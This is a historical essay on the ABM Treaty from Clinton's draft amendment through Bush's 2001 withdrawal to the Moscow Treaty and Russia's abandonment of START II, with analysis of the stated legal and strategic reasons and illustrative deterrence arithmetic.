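The compromise distinguished theatre missiles from strategic ones, and North Korea was about to blur that distinction. The Taepodong-2, with a range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, could fly farther than any target the agreements allowed in tests. A defence designed to stop it was therefore prohibited, even if its owner promised never to use it against Russian missiles.

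The agreements never took effect. The Second Agreed Statement could enter into force only together with a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as successors to the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty. There were practical reasons to include the smaller states, since two Soviet early-warning radars stood in Ukraine and the test range for Soviet interceptors was in Kazakhstan. Many Senate Republicans opposed the memorandum because they wanted the treaty gone. The Heritage Foundation's *Beware of a U.S.-Russia Deal on Missile Defense* argued that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union in 1991 and that the memorandum would create a new one. Those who wanted only to amend the treaty also had reason to hesitate, because getting five governments to agree is harder than getting two.

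The Senate had made Clinton promise to submit the memorandum for its approval. He decided to wait until Russia's parliament, the Duma, had approved START II, a 1993 treaty that would cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. Yeltsin had sent the 1997 agreements to the Duma in April 1998, according to the Arms Control Association, but the Duma approved START II only in April 2000, on the condition that it would not take effect until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements. By then Clinton wanted larger changes to the ABM Treaty, and the Congressional Research Service expected him to hold the agreements back while he negotiated them. He never submitted the agreements, so the Senate's likely refusal also kept START II from taking effect.

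### The draft protocol

In January 1999 Defense Secretary William Cohen announced $6.6 billion for a possible national missile defence. He said the system might require amendments to the ABM Treaty and noted that the United States could also withdraw. In July Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to deploy a national defence against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. He said he would decide in 2000 whether to deploy, after weighing the threat, the cost, the technology and the effect on American security as a whole, including arms control.

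The Clinton administration planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska by 2007. The first 20 would be in place in 2005, when officials thought a North Korean missile might be ready. A powerful new radar on Shemya, an island near the western end of the Aleutian chain, would track warheads coming from North Korea. The administration also planned to upgrade five early-warning radars, including one in Greenland and one in Britain.

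The number of interceptors matched the cap that had applied since 1974, but almost everything else about the system would have broken the treaty. It would defend the whole country. Alaska held neither the capital nor an ICBM field, and Shemya was far more than 150 kilometres from the interceptors. Early-warning radars would help to guide interceptors.

American negotiators gave the Russians a draft protocol in January 2000, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it that spring. It would have allowed each country to replace its one permitted site with a limited defence of its whole territory, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The rest of the treaty would have stayed in force, but either side could have asked for further negotiations from March 2001. The Americans had already outlined a later stage with about 250 interceptors at two sites, so the Russians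 knew that those negotiations would probably cover it.

In talking points that accompanied the draft, the United States assured the Russians that their forces could easily overwhelm such a system. It argued that even after deep cuts, Russia would keep enough missiles ready to launch at short notice to carry out an annihilating counterattack. American critics were appalled because Washington appeared to be encouraging Russia to keep its missiles on high alert while its warning network was decaying.

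The American assurance was sound for the forces that Russia had in 2000. The 1999 estimate put them at about 4,500 warheads on some 1,000 strategic missiles. But the same analysts expected budget constraints to cut that force sharply, and Moscow was proposing a new treaty limit of 1,500 warheads. Suppose that a surprise attack destroyed 90% or 95% of 1,500 warheads (both rates are invented), that each interceptor had a 50% chance of success, and that the defender again spread its interceptors evenly.

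| Russian warheads left after a first strike | Warheads that land against 100 interceptors | Warheads that land against 250 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 75 | about 31 | about 8 |

Under the system Clinton proposed, Russia could still have retaliated with terrible force in both cases. The larger system would have begun to threaten that retaliation if the first strike had gone very well for the attacker. A Russian planner who accepted every American statement about 100 interceptors would still have worried about what the United States might build next.

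China took no part in these talks but had more to lose. About 20 of its ICBMs could reach the United States, each with a single warhead. Firing five interceptors at each warhead would let fewer than one of the 20 through on average. This supports Chinese officials' claim that a defence aimed at North Korea would in practice work against China. It also suggests how a party's response to one state outside an agreement can worsen its relations with another.

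### Russia's counter-offers

Russian officials objected that the radars would serve as a base for a much larger defence, the danger that had shaped Article I in 1972. They also thought the Americans had exaggerated the North Korean danger, and they preferred to handle it through diplomacy and controls on missile technology.

Some evidence supported them. In September 1999 North Korea pledged to stop testing long-range missiles while talks with Washington continued, and the United States announced that it would ease sanctions. Cirincione noted that this came about a week after the agencies released their estimate, and argued that very little of the forecast threat would remain without North Korea.

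Clinton met Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, in Moscow in June 2000. In a joint statement of 4 June they agreed that the world faced a dangerous and growing threat from the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that could deliver them. They recalled that the ABM Treaty provided for the parties to consider changes in the strategic situation, and reaffirmed the treaty as a cornerstone of stability. Putin had accepted, at least in general terms, the American view of the threat from third parties, but he rejected amending the treaty in response.

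Just before the summit, Putin offered an alternative, suggesting that Russia and the United States jointly develop a defence that would hit missiles shortly after launch. In Rome the next day he proposed a shared European defence against shorter-range missiles. A missile is easiest to find while its engines burn, before it can release decoys, but the burn lasts only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. Interceptors on ships or on Russian soil near North Korea could therefore reach a missile rising from that country but not one launched from silos deep in the Russian interior. Because the location itself would limit what the defence could hit, Russia would not have to rely on promises about its purpose.

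But nobody had an interceptor of this kind ready, and developing one would have taken until well after 2005. Basing it on ships would have broken Article V, so this plan would probably have needed amendments too. A commander would have had to fire within a minute or two of detecting a launch, with no time to ask a second government for permission. The European proposal would not have protected the United States at all. American officials replied that Putin's ideas could supplement their system but not replace it, and some suspected he was mainly trying to divide Washington from its European allies. In July he travelled to Pyongyang and reported that the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, would give up his missile programme if other countries launched satellites for him.

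### The decision to wait

Of three attempts to intercept a target in space, one had succeeded, in October 1999, and two had missed. In the second miss, on 8 July 2000, the part of the interceptor meant to hit the target failed to separate from its rocket.

The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which added a deadline. Builders could work on Shemya for only part of the year, and they had to start in the spring of 2001 to have the radar ready in 2005. Government lawyers disagreed about how much construction would break the treaty. On a strict reading, the United States would have had to give notice in late 2000, during a presidential election.

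On 1 September 2000, in a speech at Georgetown University, Clinton announced that he would not authorise deployment, leaving the decision to his successor. He said he did not have enough confidence in the technology or in the operational effectiveness of the whole system. He also said he needed more time with Russia and with American allies, whose territory would hold some of the radars.

### Was a bargain possible?

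One argument for amendment is that Russia would have given up little in the short run. It would have kept a limit of 100 interceptors, a ban on defences in space and at sea, and the right to build an equivalent system. The parties had already amended the treaty in 1974. Russia had discussed a joint defence with the United States in 1992, agreed in 1997 that theatre defences could grow with the threat from other countries, and accepted in 2000 that this threat was real. It could no longer afford a large arsenal, so it wanted an arms reduction treaty that would cut American numbers along with its own, and Clinton could offer one. Without an amendment, the United States might leave the ABM Treaty, and then there would be no limit on defences at all. On this view, Clinton ran out of time. He had an unproven system and only a few months left in office, and the new Russian president had little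 reason to settle with him when he could wait for Clinton's successor.

Sceptics can point to the Senate, where an amendment needed 67 votes. In April 2000 Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, declared that any new missile defence agreement Clinton made would be dead on arrival. Senators who wanted more interceptors, or ships and satellites, thought a modest amendment was worse than none because it would prolong the treaty. Russia had little reason to make concessions for an amendment that the Senate would probably reject.

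Even with a friendlier Senate, a deeper difficulty would have remained. The two governments could agree on a number of interceptors, but they could not control how many missiles North Korea would build or how well it would disguise its warheads. The 1999 analysts thought that hostile states could have simple decoys ready by the time they tested their first ICBMs. A defence that faced 100 objects instead of five would need more interceptors or better radars, which would require another amendment that Russia could refuse. The protocol's clause on further negotiations was an acknowledgement of this problem. In Washington's view, an amended treaty would have given Moscow a veto over protection against a third country. Moscow would have seen each concession as the starting point for the next request, prompted by a danger over which Russia had no influence.

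## 2001: the decision to leave and the reasons given

George W. Bush, who became president on 20 January 2001, was much less interested than Clinton in an amended treaty. He had campaigned for a larger missile defence that would cover allies as well as the United States, and he made Donald Rumsfeld, the chairman of the 1998 commission, his secretary of defence. But he had not yet decided to leave the ABM Treaty, and his advisers argued about it for most of the year.

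The fullest account of that argument comes from officials who wanted to leave. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) contains what Robert Joseph and John Rood, formerly of the National Security Council staff, and Douglas Feith, formerly of the Pentagon, told a Heritage Foundation audience in June 2012. The event celebrated the withdrawal, so the speakers had some reason to remember the campaign as well planned. Even so, Rood said that in early 2001 he could not tell how it would end.

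Joseph first changed how the administration described the treaty. Clinton's officials had called it the cornerstone of strategic stability, but within days of Bush's inauguration the White House sent every department and embassy new talking points that called it a relic of the Cold War. By mid-February, Joseph recalled, Bush had signed guidance entitled "Transforming Deterrence", which made defending the country against a small missile attack central. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Orders Strategic Policy Review*, Bush issued a classified directive dated 15 February, probably the same document, telling the Pentagon to assess the proper balance between offensive nuclear forces and defences. Neither account describes him ordering a withdrawal at this stage.

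Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was already committed to missile defence. When a television interviewer asked him on 4 February whether he would scrap the treaty if necessary, he answered that the administration was going forward with missile defence because it served the national interest. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, pointed out that this commitment complicated the consultations he was promising to allies, since the administration had ruled out changing its mind except for technical reasons.

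### The speech of 1 May and the argument over amendment

Bush made his public case on 1 May at the National Defense University in Washington (full text in the Arms Control Association's *President Bush's Speech on Nuclear Strategy*). He argued that the most urgent threat now came from "a small number of missiles" in the hands of irresponsible states, rather than from thousands of Soviet missiles. He named one leader, Saddam Hussein of Iraq. Bush said the world had joined forces to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but would have faced a very different situation if Saddam had been able to threaten nuclear blackmail. The intelligence analysts had described the same concern about American freedom of action in 1999. Bush did not mention terrorist groups as a missile threat.

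Bush promised allies "real consultations", with no decisions made in advance, but said that the United States must "move beyond the constraints" of the treaty. Boese noted at the time, in *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*, that Bush gave few details of what would replace it. Rood, who joined the staff soon afterwards, asked Joseph what "move beyond" meant, and Joseph said they still had to define it. The phrase could mean amending the treaty, withdrawing in phases or withdrawing completely under Article XV.

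Powell wanted to keep the treaty until a test or construction project conflicted with it, reach near-term understandings with Russia, and perhaps seek modest amendments later. Vice President Dick Cheney, Rumsfeld and John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, wanted to withdraw. Rumsfeld compared amending the treaty in stages to "cutting off the tail of a dog an inch at a time". Rood thought Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty in stages had failed partly because the Russians correctly judged that Clinton would not withdraw if they refused.

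At one point Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, seemed to be leaning towards Powell, and she asked Joseph's office which amendments the programme would need. Rood went through the treaty article by article, changing as few words as he could. Article I would have to permit a defence of the national territory instead of forbidding it, Article VI would have to permit giving other weapons the ability to counter strategic missiles, and Article IX would have to permit transfers to other countries. He concluded that these small edits would reverse the treaty's meaning. As far as he knew, Rice never mentioned amending it again.

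Rood's exercise was persuasive because it assumed a much larger programme than Clinton's draft protocol would have allowed, with several layers of defence, some of them at sea, and bases on allied soil. Amending the treaty to permit that programme would have left little of it. Clinton's draft had also reversed Article I, but it had kept a cap of 100 interceptors and the bans on defences at sea and in space, which did most to protect Russia's ability to retaliate.

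Powell persuaded his colleagues to try once more to keep the treaty, which could survive for the time being if Russia accepted that the planned missile defence activities complied with it. Joseph, Bolton and a Pentagon official, J. D. Crouch, briefed General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, on those activities. Baluyevsky answered that they would clearly violate it, and that Russia expected the United States to observe the treaty for as long as it remained a party. Rood agreed that the activities would violate the treaty.

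In August 2001 American officials proposed that the United States and Russia leave the treaty together. A joint exit would have spared Washington from claiming that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, because two parties that agree to end a treaty need no exit clause. Russia refused. It would have given up its legal objection to an American missile shield and received nothing binding in return.

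### From 11 September to the notice

The Democrats took control of the Senate during 2001 and added a provision to the annual defence bill that barred the Pentagon from conducting tests in breach of the treaty without congressional approval. Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that both supporters and critics of missile defence thought the terrorist attacks of 11 September had proved them right, but the Democrats shelved their provision to present a united front. Boese's *Democrats Say Debate on Missile Defense Not Over* reports that on 1 October Senator Robert Byrd and the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, Senator Carl Levin, insisted that the debate was not over. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the next day.

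On 19 September, the German broadcaster ARD asked Vladimir Putin whether the attacks showed that America needed a missile shield (transcript in Disarmament Diplomacy, *Interview with Russian President*, 2001). He replied that the terrorists had used civilian aircraft, and that a national missile defence protects only against ballistic missiles. He accepted that the United States had the right to withdraw on six months' notice, and said Russia would not "stage any hysteria" if it did. But he objected that about 30 other agreements rested on the ABM Treaty, and that the Americans were offering nothing to replace it.

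On 25 October Rumsfeld disclosed that he had postponed three tests in which radars would have tracked missiles, because they would have violated the treaty. In one test, a ship's Aegis radar was to track an interceptor while a radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California tracked the target, a strategic missile. The treaty did not allow sea-based radars to track interceptors, and it allowed a radar like the one in California to track strategic missiles only at an agreed test range. Postponing the tests kept the United States within the treaty, and disclosing the delay gave the public a concrete example of the treaty restricting tests, about three weeks before Putin was due in the United States.

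Bush and Putin met in Washington and at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, in mid-November. On 13 November Bush pledged to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads over time, and Putin also committed Russia to deep cuts, but they did not agree about the ABM Treaty. Powell was still suggesting in public that month that the United States could stay in the treaty and tell Moscow about each test, though his colleagues had apparently stopped listening to him. Bush reportedly telephoned Putin on 7 December to say that an announcement was coming, and he made it in the White House Rose Garden on 13 December.

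### The notice, claim by claim

The U.S. embassy in Moscow delivered a short diplomatic note, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine received the same text. The State Department officially released it as *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces it alongside Bush's remarks.

After citing Article XV, the administration acknowledged that its treaty partner, the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist in 1991, although it did not conclude that the treaty had lapsed. Feith had argued that it had lapsed when he was a private lawyer in the 1990s, and had sued the Clinton administration over the issue on behalf of some 40 members of Congress. But soon after Feith joined the Pentagon, Rumsfeld told him that Bush would treat the treaty as in force and withdraw under its terms. Sending the note to all four of the former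 Soviet states that a memorandum had made successors was consistent with this, even though the Senate had never approved the memorandum.

The administration then described its relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial". This was a reason the treaty was no longer needed, but Article XV requires extraordinary events that endanger the withdrawing party's supreme interests, and good relations do not endanger them.

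The fourth paragraph describes the events: since 1972, "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. Few people disputed this. Senator Joseph Biden, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading opponent of withdrawal, agreed that terrorists and hostile states had tried to buy nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the ABM Treaty regulated defences against strategic ballistic missiles, which are one way of delivering such weapons, and not the weapons themselves.

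The administration then claimed that some of these entities were prepared to use such weapons against the United States, and that this had "recently been demonstrated", but did not say by what. It probably meant the attacks of 11 September, in which the hijackers killed thousands of people with airliners. Those attacks showed a readiness for mass murder, and it is reasonable to infer a readiness to use nuclear or biological weapons, but the attacks did not demonstrate it. The administration may instead have meant the anthrax that somebody had posted to senators and news organisations that autumn. This was a biological weapon, but in December 2001 investigators did not know who had sent it, and the FBI eventually concluded that the culprit was a scientist at an American army laboratory.

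Only the next sentence concerned the subject of the treaty. The administration wrote that a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, "including long-range ballistic missiles", to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The word "developing" was careful, as nobody in Washington claimed that a new hostile state already had such a missile in service.

The two sentences describe different groups. The people who had shown that they would attack the American homeland had no long-range missiles or means of building them, and the states working on such missiles had not attacked it. The administration joined the two sentences with "Moreover" and concluded that "these events" posed a direct threat to American territory. It did not identify any state or group that had both the will to attack the American homeland and a long-range missile.

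Neither the withdrawal note nor Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, names any state as a threat, not even North Korea or Iran, the two countries on which the forecasts of the 1990s had concentrated. Bush spoke of "terrorists who strike without warning" and "rogue states who seek weapons of mass destruction". A year later, he named North Korea in National Security Presidential Directive 23, an unpublished order on missile defence that The Washington Times (2003) obtained. The directive gives North Korea as an example of a state pursuing weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to coerce the United States. Rood and Joseph, who helped to write the directive, had also worked on the withdrawal.

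Leaving the states unnamed had diplomatic advantages, as Harriman had found in 1963 when he wanted a clause that covered China without mentioning it. It also made the stated reason hard to test. If Washington had cited North Korea, Russia could have pointed to that country's pledge to suspend long-range missile tests, or offered to help extend it. But no single government could remove a threat attributed to "a number of states" by changing its behaviour.

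The administration's conclusion went further than the danger it described. The United States "must develop, test, and deploy" missile defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its friends and allies. The three verbs come from Article V, Article I forbade the defence of national territory, and defending allies would often have conflicted with Article IX. The note Russia received set no upper limit on these defences, although Powell told reporters the same day that the system would deal with irresponsible states "that might come up with a couple of missiles".

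### Had Bush made up his mind before the attacks?

In the Rose Garden, Bush tied the withdrawal to 11 September, saying the attacks had made the new dangers "all too clear". Most of the policy predated the attacks. The White House had begun to disown the treaty in January, Bush had called for moving beyond it in May, and his officials had asked Russia to abandon it in August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still* (2012) describes getting rid of the treaty as a goal of the administration from the time it took power.

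The remaining question in the autumn was how to leave, and possibly when. The legal scholar Emily Penney wrote that the administration announced its plan to withdraw unilaterally less than a week after the attacks. That is hard to reconcile with Rumsfeld's decision in October to postpone tests because of the treaty, or with Powell's public suggestion in November. More likely, officials repeated in September that they would withdraw unilaterally if necessary, and Bush decided to do so after the November summit failed to produce a joint withdrawal.

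The September 11 attacks removed obstacles to a policy that already existed. The Senate's restriction on testing disappeared, as did much of the resistance to higher military spending. In December Congress approved about $7.8 billion for missile defence, $2.5 billion more than the year before. The attacks also changed Bush's argument. In May he had described the danger as governments with a few missiles, but in December he put terrorists first and said that they too were seeking to strike by missile.

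An earlier decision does not make the stated reason false. The administration could fairly reply that it had been warning of unconventional threats for months and that 11 September confirmed the warning. The Rumsfeld Commission, the 1999 intelligence estimate and the law Clinton signed in 1999 all treated missiles from small states as a serious concern. But the chronology undermines the suggestion that something in the autumn of 2001 had newly jeopardised American interests in a way that only missile defence could address.

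### Did the treaty block necessary work?

Bush objected to the treaty on practical grounds, saying it prevented the United States from developing effective defences. In June Rumsfeld had warned NATO ministers that American tests would soon begin "bumping up" against it, although he declined to say which tests or when.

The main programme was proceeding without breaching the treaty. After the two misses in 2000, its interceptors hit their targets on 14 July and 3 December 2001, the second hit coming ten days before the notice of withdrawal. In these early trials, the mock warheads carried a transponder that helped guide the interceptor to the right area. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who directed the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, said the tests had never been intended as a basis for an early decision to deploy. A Pentagon report from August 2000, which Congress did not receive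 until May 2001, had found the technology too immature for anyone to estimate how well it would work or when it would be ready. To address this, 26 flight tests were scheduled to the end of fiscal year 2006.

In a Senate speech on 12 December, *Defeating and Preventing Terrorism Takes More Than Missile Defense*, Biden (2001) cited the Pentagon's missile defence chief, who had told Congress earlier that year that all the necessary scheduled tests could go ahead without breaching the treaty. He also cited Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of testing, who wrote the August 2000 report and thought that several years of useful tests could be done within the treaty. Biden said the Pentagon had since added features to the programme that might cause a breach, but that scientists considered them far from necessary.

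The October postponements and the plan for Alaska both show that the treaty constrained the administration in some cases. The administration wanted to build a test site in Alaska by the end of 2004, with five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, and PBS (2001) reported that construction was to start in the spring of 2002. The treaty allowed test launchers only at ranges that both parties had agreed on, and none of these were in Alaska. Officials also said that Fort Greely could serve as an "emergency" defence, which brought it close to the base for a national defence that Article I prohibited. To break ground in the spring, Bush had to give notice by about the end of the year, the same deadline that Clinton had faced in 2000.

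But the need for the site was disputed. Its supporters wanted test flights that looked more like missiles coming from north-east Asia. Critics cited by Kile saw no clear reason for it in the defects that earlier review panels had identified, and suspected it was a way to begin deployment under the name of testing. Biden said the silos would be ready before either the interceptor or a realistically tested "kill vehicle", the part that strikes the warhead.

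Amending the treaty was a possible alternative to withdrawal. Russia had said that it would agree to changes allowing more testing, and on the day of the announcement Putin told the *Financial Times* that he had been "prepared for certain modifications of the treaty", according to AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001). He complained that the Americans had offered nothing specific, only "insistent requests" to leave together. Rumsfeld maintained that Washington had made a number of proposals, but he conceded that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis on which to withdraw together, which largely supports Putin's version of the talks.

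How far Putin would have gone is unknown. He would probably have agreed to a few more radar tests, but permission to test interceptors at sea or in space would have worried Russia much more. The administration's complaint was strongest here, because Article V banned even the testing of such systems. But some of the options it wanted to explore barely existed. When the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of several systems in January 2002, it could not do so for a sea-based defence against missiles in their first minutes of flight, because the Pentagon had not released even a preliminary description of one.

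In late 2001 the treaty was an obstacle to a few tests, one construction site and a range of future experiments, but not yet to deploying a working missile defence, because the United States did not have one.

### Did the remedy suit the threat?

Putin pressed this point in the same interview. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* (2001) quotes him as saying that the treaty was about strategic ballistic missiles, that no terrorist group or rogue state possessed such missiles, and that they were "hardly likely ever to have" them. The argument was shrewd because, if the treaty concerns only strategic missiles, hijacked aircraft, smuggled bombs and short-range rockets do not support the American case for leaving it. That case then rests mostly on a forecast that terrorists or rogue states will acquire strategic missiles.

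Terrorists almost certainly could not build a missile capable of reaching the United States. A missile that can cross an ocean requires factories, engineers, years of work and a launch site that satellites can watch. A group that wanted to attack an American city had easier ways. Biden's example was a nuclear weapon in the hull of a rusty tanker heading for New York or San Francisco. The administration could at most argue that a hostile government might one day share its missiles with such a group, and Bush's phrase about terrorists "and some of those who support them" was broad enough to cover that possibility.

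Putin was right that hostile states had no ICBMs in December 2001, but his claim that they were "hardly likely ever" to have them was a bold prediction. North Korea had not flown the Taepodong-2, which American analysts had expected it to test in 1999. Those analysts still thought North Korea would most likely have an ICBM by 2015, and Putin had signed a statement in June 2000 acknowledging a growing danger from the spread of missiles. His position was consistent with that statement only if the danger was limited to missiles of less than intercontinental range.

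The American military's assessment also seemed to support the critics. On the day of the announcement, Levin and Biden both pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat to American security. Biden had made the same point in July when he opened a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the treaty, recorded in *The Administration's Missile Defense Program and the ABM Treaty* (2001). In the transcript published by Roll Call, he added that such an attack would obviously be devastating if it happened. In a speech on 10 September, which RFE/RL recalled three months later, he had argued that the cost of a shield was unjustifiable when terrorism was the more likely danger.

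Bush and his aides replied that the September 11 attacks proved the need for a missile shield, because they showed that enemies of the United States would do what had seemed unthinkable. This answers critics who relied on America's enemies to act sensibly, but not those who asked how these enemies would attack. The attackers had gone around every existing defence, and a missile defence would have given the next group another reason to use something other than missiles.

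The administration had a better reply, which it had made before September: a low probability does not settle the matter when the harm is very large and the preparations take years. Any defence begun in 2001 would be ready several years later, by which time the ranking might have changed. Bush made a related argument in the 2002 directive, calling missile defence a hedge against military surprises and intelligence failures.

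The other argument was that a missile could harm the United States without being launched. Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told Congress in July 2001 that a regional aggressor might start a war believing that its missiles would keep the Americans out. On this view, even an unproven defence would make the aggressor less confident. The Joint Chiefs' ranking does not refute this argument, because it concerns the likelihood of an attack and Wolfowitz was worried about the effect of a threat. But the argument is a weaker ground for leaving a treaty, because the freedom to intervene in a distant war is less obviously a "supreme interest" than the survival of American cities. That may be why the administration made the argument in speeches and testimony but cited only a "direct threat to the territory and security of the United States" in the notice.

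Critics also compared missile defence with other uses of the money. Biden cited a bipartisan report by Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler that proposed spending $30 billion over eight to ten years to secure Russia's nuclear materials, from which terrorists were most likely to obtain a bomb. That was $3 billion to $4 billion a year, roughly half of what Congress had just approved for missile defence. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of Clinton's system of 100 interceptors alone at $23 billion to $25 billion by 2015. Two days before announcing the withdrawal, Bush had listed the fight against proliferation ahead of missile defence among his priorities in a speech at the Citadel, a military college. Biden noted that Bush's administration had sought less money for the programme that dismantled Russian missiles, pending a review.

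He also raised the alternative of a deal with North Korea. He said the United States had been close to one at the end of 2000, under which North Korea would give up its long-range missiles and its missile sales. Such a deal would have addressed the third-party threat directly, without any change to the treaty with Russia. Supporters of a shield could answer that North Korea might cheat, and that a deal with one country would leave others free to build missiles.

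### The reactions

Most governments disapproved quietly. On 29 November, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5 to preserve the treaty, with 62 abstentions; many states seem to have preferred not to take a side. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that American allies said almost nothing critical in public. A Pentagon official said that no NATO defence minister had objected at a meeting on 18 December. A European diplomat in Washington described the silence as "resignation in the face of facts" rather than support. France took formal note of the decision and called for binding rules to keep the strategic balance stable.

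The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* collects many of the statements on the decision. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the governments of Sweden and New Zealand regretted it and feared an arms race. Powell denied there was any basis for an arms race, since Russia had just offered to cut its own warheads.

His assurance was harder to apply to China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States. The day before the announcement, Powell told the Chinese foreign minister and ambassador that the system would not be aimed at their deterrent. President Jiang Zemin took calls from both Bush and Putin, stressed the importance of the arms control system and offered to work with other countries to uphold stability. China's foreign ministry asked Washington to consider the opinion of the majority of nations, apparently a reference to the vote in New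 York. This response was mild after years of loud objections. Biden had predicted that China would respond by building more missiles.

Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. Igor Ivanov, his foreign minister, dismissed the security argument and called the withdrawal "a political decision, reflecting a specific ideology". Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, appeared beside Rumsfeld in Brussels on 17 December and asked why other countries should abide by their agreements if one country did not. The question had little legal force, because the United States was using a clause that Russia had agreed to and was observing the notice period, though it had more force as a political point, since other governments would see how little a powerful state had to prove before leaving a treaty.

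*Senior Senate Democrats Criticize Bush ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (Dannheisser, 2001) reports that Republicans in Congress tended to support the president. Levin warned of an "action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons, nearly the phrase McNamara had used in 1967. Biden told the Senate that invoking Article XV was "a bit of a stretch", since no new enemy had deployed an ICBM. He told reporters that the dangers the administration cited did not meet the supreme-interests test. He admitted that this would make a "nice legal argument" but doubted that it would stop the president.

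## 2001 to 2026: how Russia responded

In a televised address on 13 December 2001, Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia and the United States, "unlike other nuclear powers", had long had the means to get through missile defences (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). He also asked for a binding agreement to cut each country's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads.

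The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), issued the same day, welcomed Putin's reassurance and agreed that the decision did not threaten Russia. Putin's statement weakened the case of American critics, who had warned for years that withdrawal would provoke Moscow. His remark about other nuclear powers drew less attention, although it implied that China had more to fear than Russia did.

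### Why Putin could afford to stay calm

Russian officials had previously threatened a much harsher response. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, updated in June 2002, lists the steps they had mentioned, including leaving a range of agreements on offensive weapons, putting several warheads on each ICBM and deploying new intermediate-range missiles.

Russia's arsenal was still large enough to make these steps unnecessary. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research group, counted 5,518 strategic warheads in January 2002. If an American surprise attack had destroyed 95% of them, about 276 would have survived. A hundred interceptors, each with an even chance of a hit, would have stopped about 50, and more than 220 would have landed. The United States had no such force. According to Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental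 group that follows Russian nuclear matters, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told reporters in June 2002 that the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality", and that there was therefore no need to retaliate.

But the arsenal was ageing, and it had already shrunk by nearly half from the 10,271 strategic warheads the Soviet Union had in 1990. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ready to Reduce to 1,500 Warheads* estimated that most of Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers would be past their intended service lives by the end of the decade, and that the budget was already too small to maintain them. Because Russia's numbers would fall in any case, Putin still wanted the arms reduction treaty that Moscow had sought in 2000, and a quarrel over the ABM Treaty might have prevented it.

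Putin had joined the American campaign against terrorism in autumn 2001 and hoped for benefits in return, such as closer relations with NATO and better terms of trade. His restraint drew criticism at home. The Jamestown Foundation reported that some commentators in Moscow saw the withdrawal as a humiliation for Putin, who had taken political risks to help Washington. General Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the general staff, warned that the withdrawal might lead to a new round of the arms race.

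### The Moscow Treaty

Bush was willing to make his cuts without a treaty, but Putin wanted them in writing. On 24 May 2002 the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, which has five short articles. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, puts the starting levels at 5,949 for the United States and 5,858 for Russia.

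The treaty let each government decide which missiles, submarines and bombers to keep, and it did not require either to destroy any warheads. The United States counted only warheads that were "operationally deployed", so it could put the rest in storage and later return them to its missiles. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, a 1991 treaty that was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the deadline for the cuts. The limit took effect on the last day of 2012, the same day the treaty expired.

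It was also easier to leave than the ABM Treaty, because a party had to give only three months' written notice and no reason. Rusk had objected to this freedom to cancel in Gromyko's 1963 draft.

In NTI's account, Russia gained a legally binding document that confirmed its standing as the world's second nuclear power. In a joint declaration signed the same day, the two governments also promised to share information about their missile defence programmes, let each other's officials watch tests, open a joint centre for early-warning data and study possible joint research. The centre never opened. The promises were political, so Russia had no treaty right to hold the United States to them.

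### The end of START II and the heavy missiles

The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. The ministry's reasons were that the United States had not ratified START II together with the 1997 agreements and had left the ABM Treaty. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) reproduces the statement.

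START II had never entered into force, but a government that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Russia's declaration released it from that duty. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the declaration "more symbolic than substantive" because START II was unlikely ever to take effect and the Moscow Treaty set lower limits. A State Department spokesman said Washington had known the declaration was coming.

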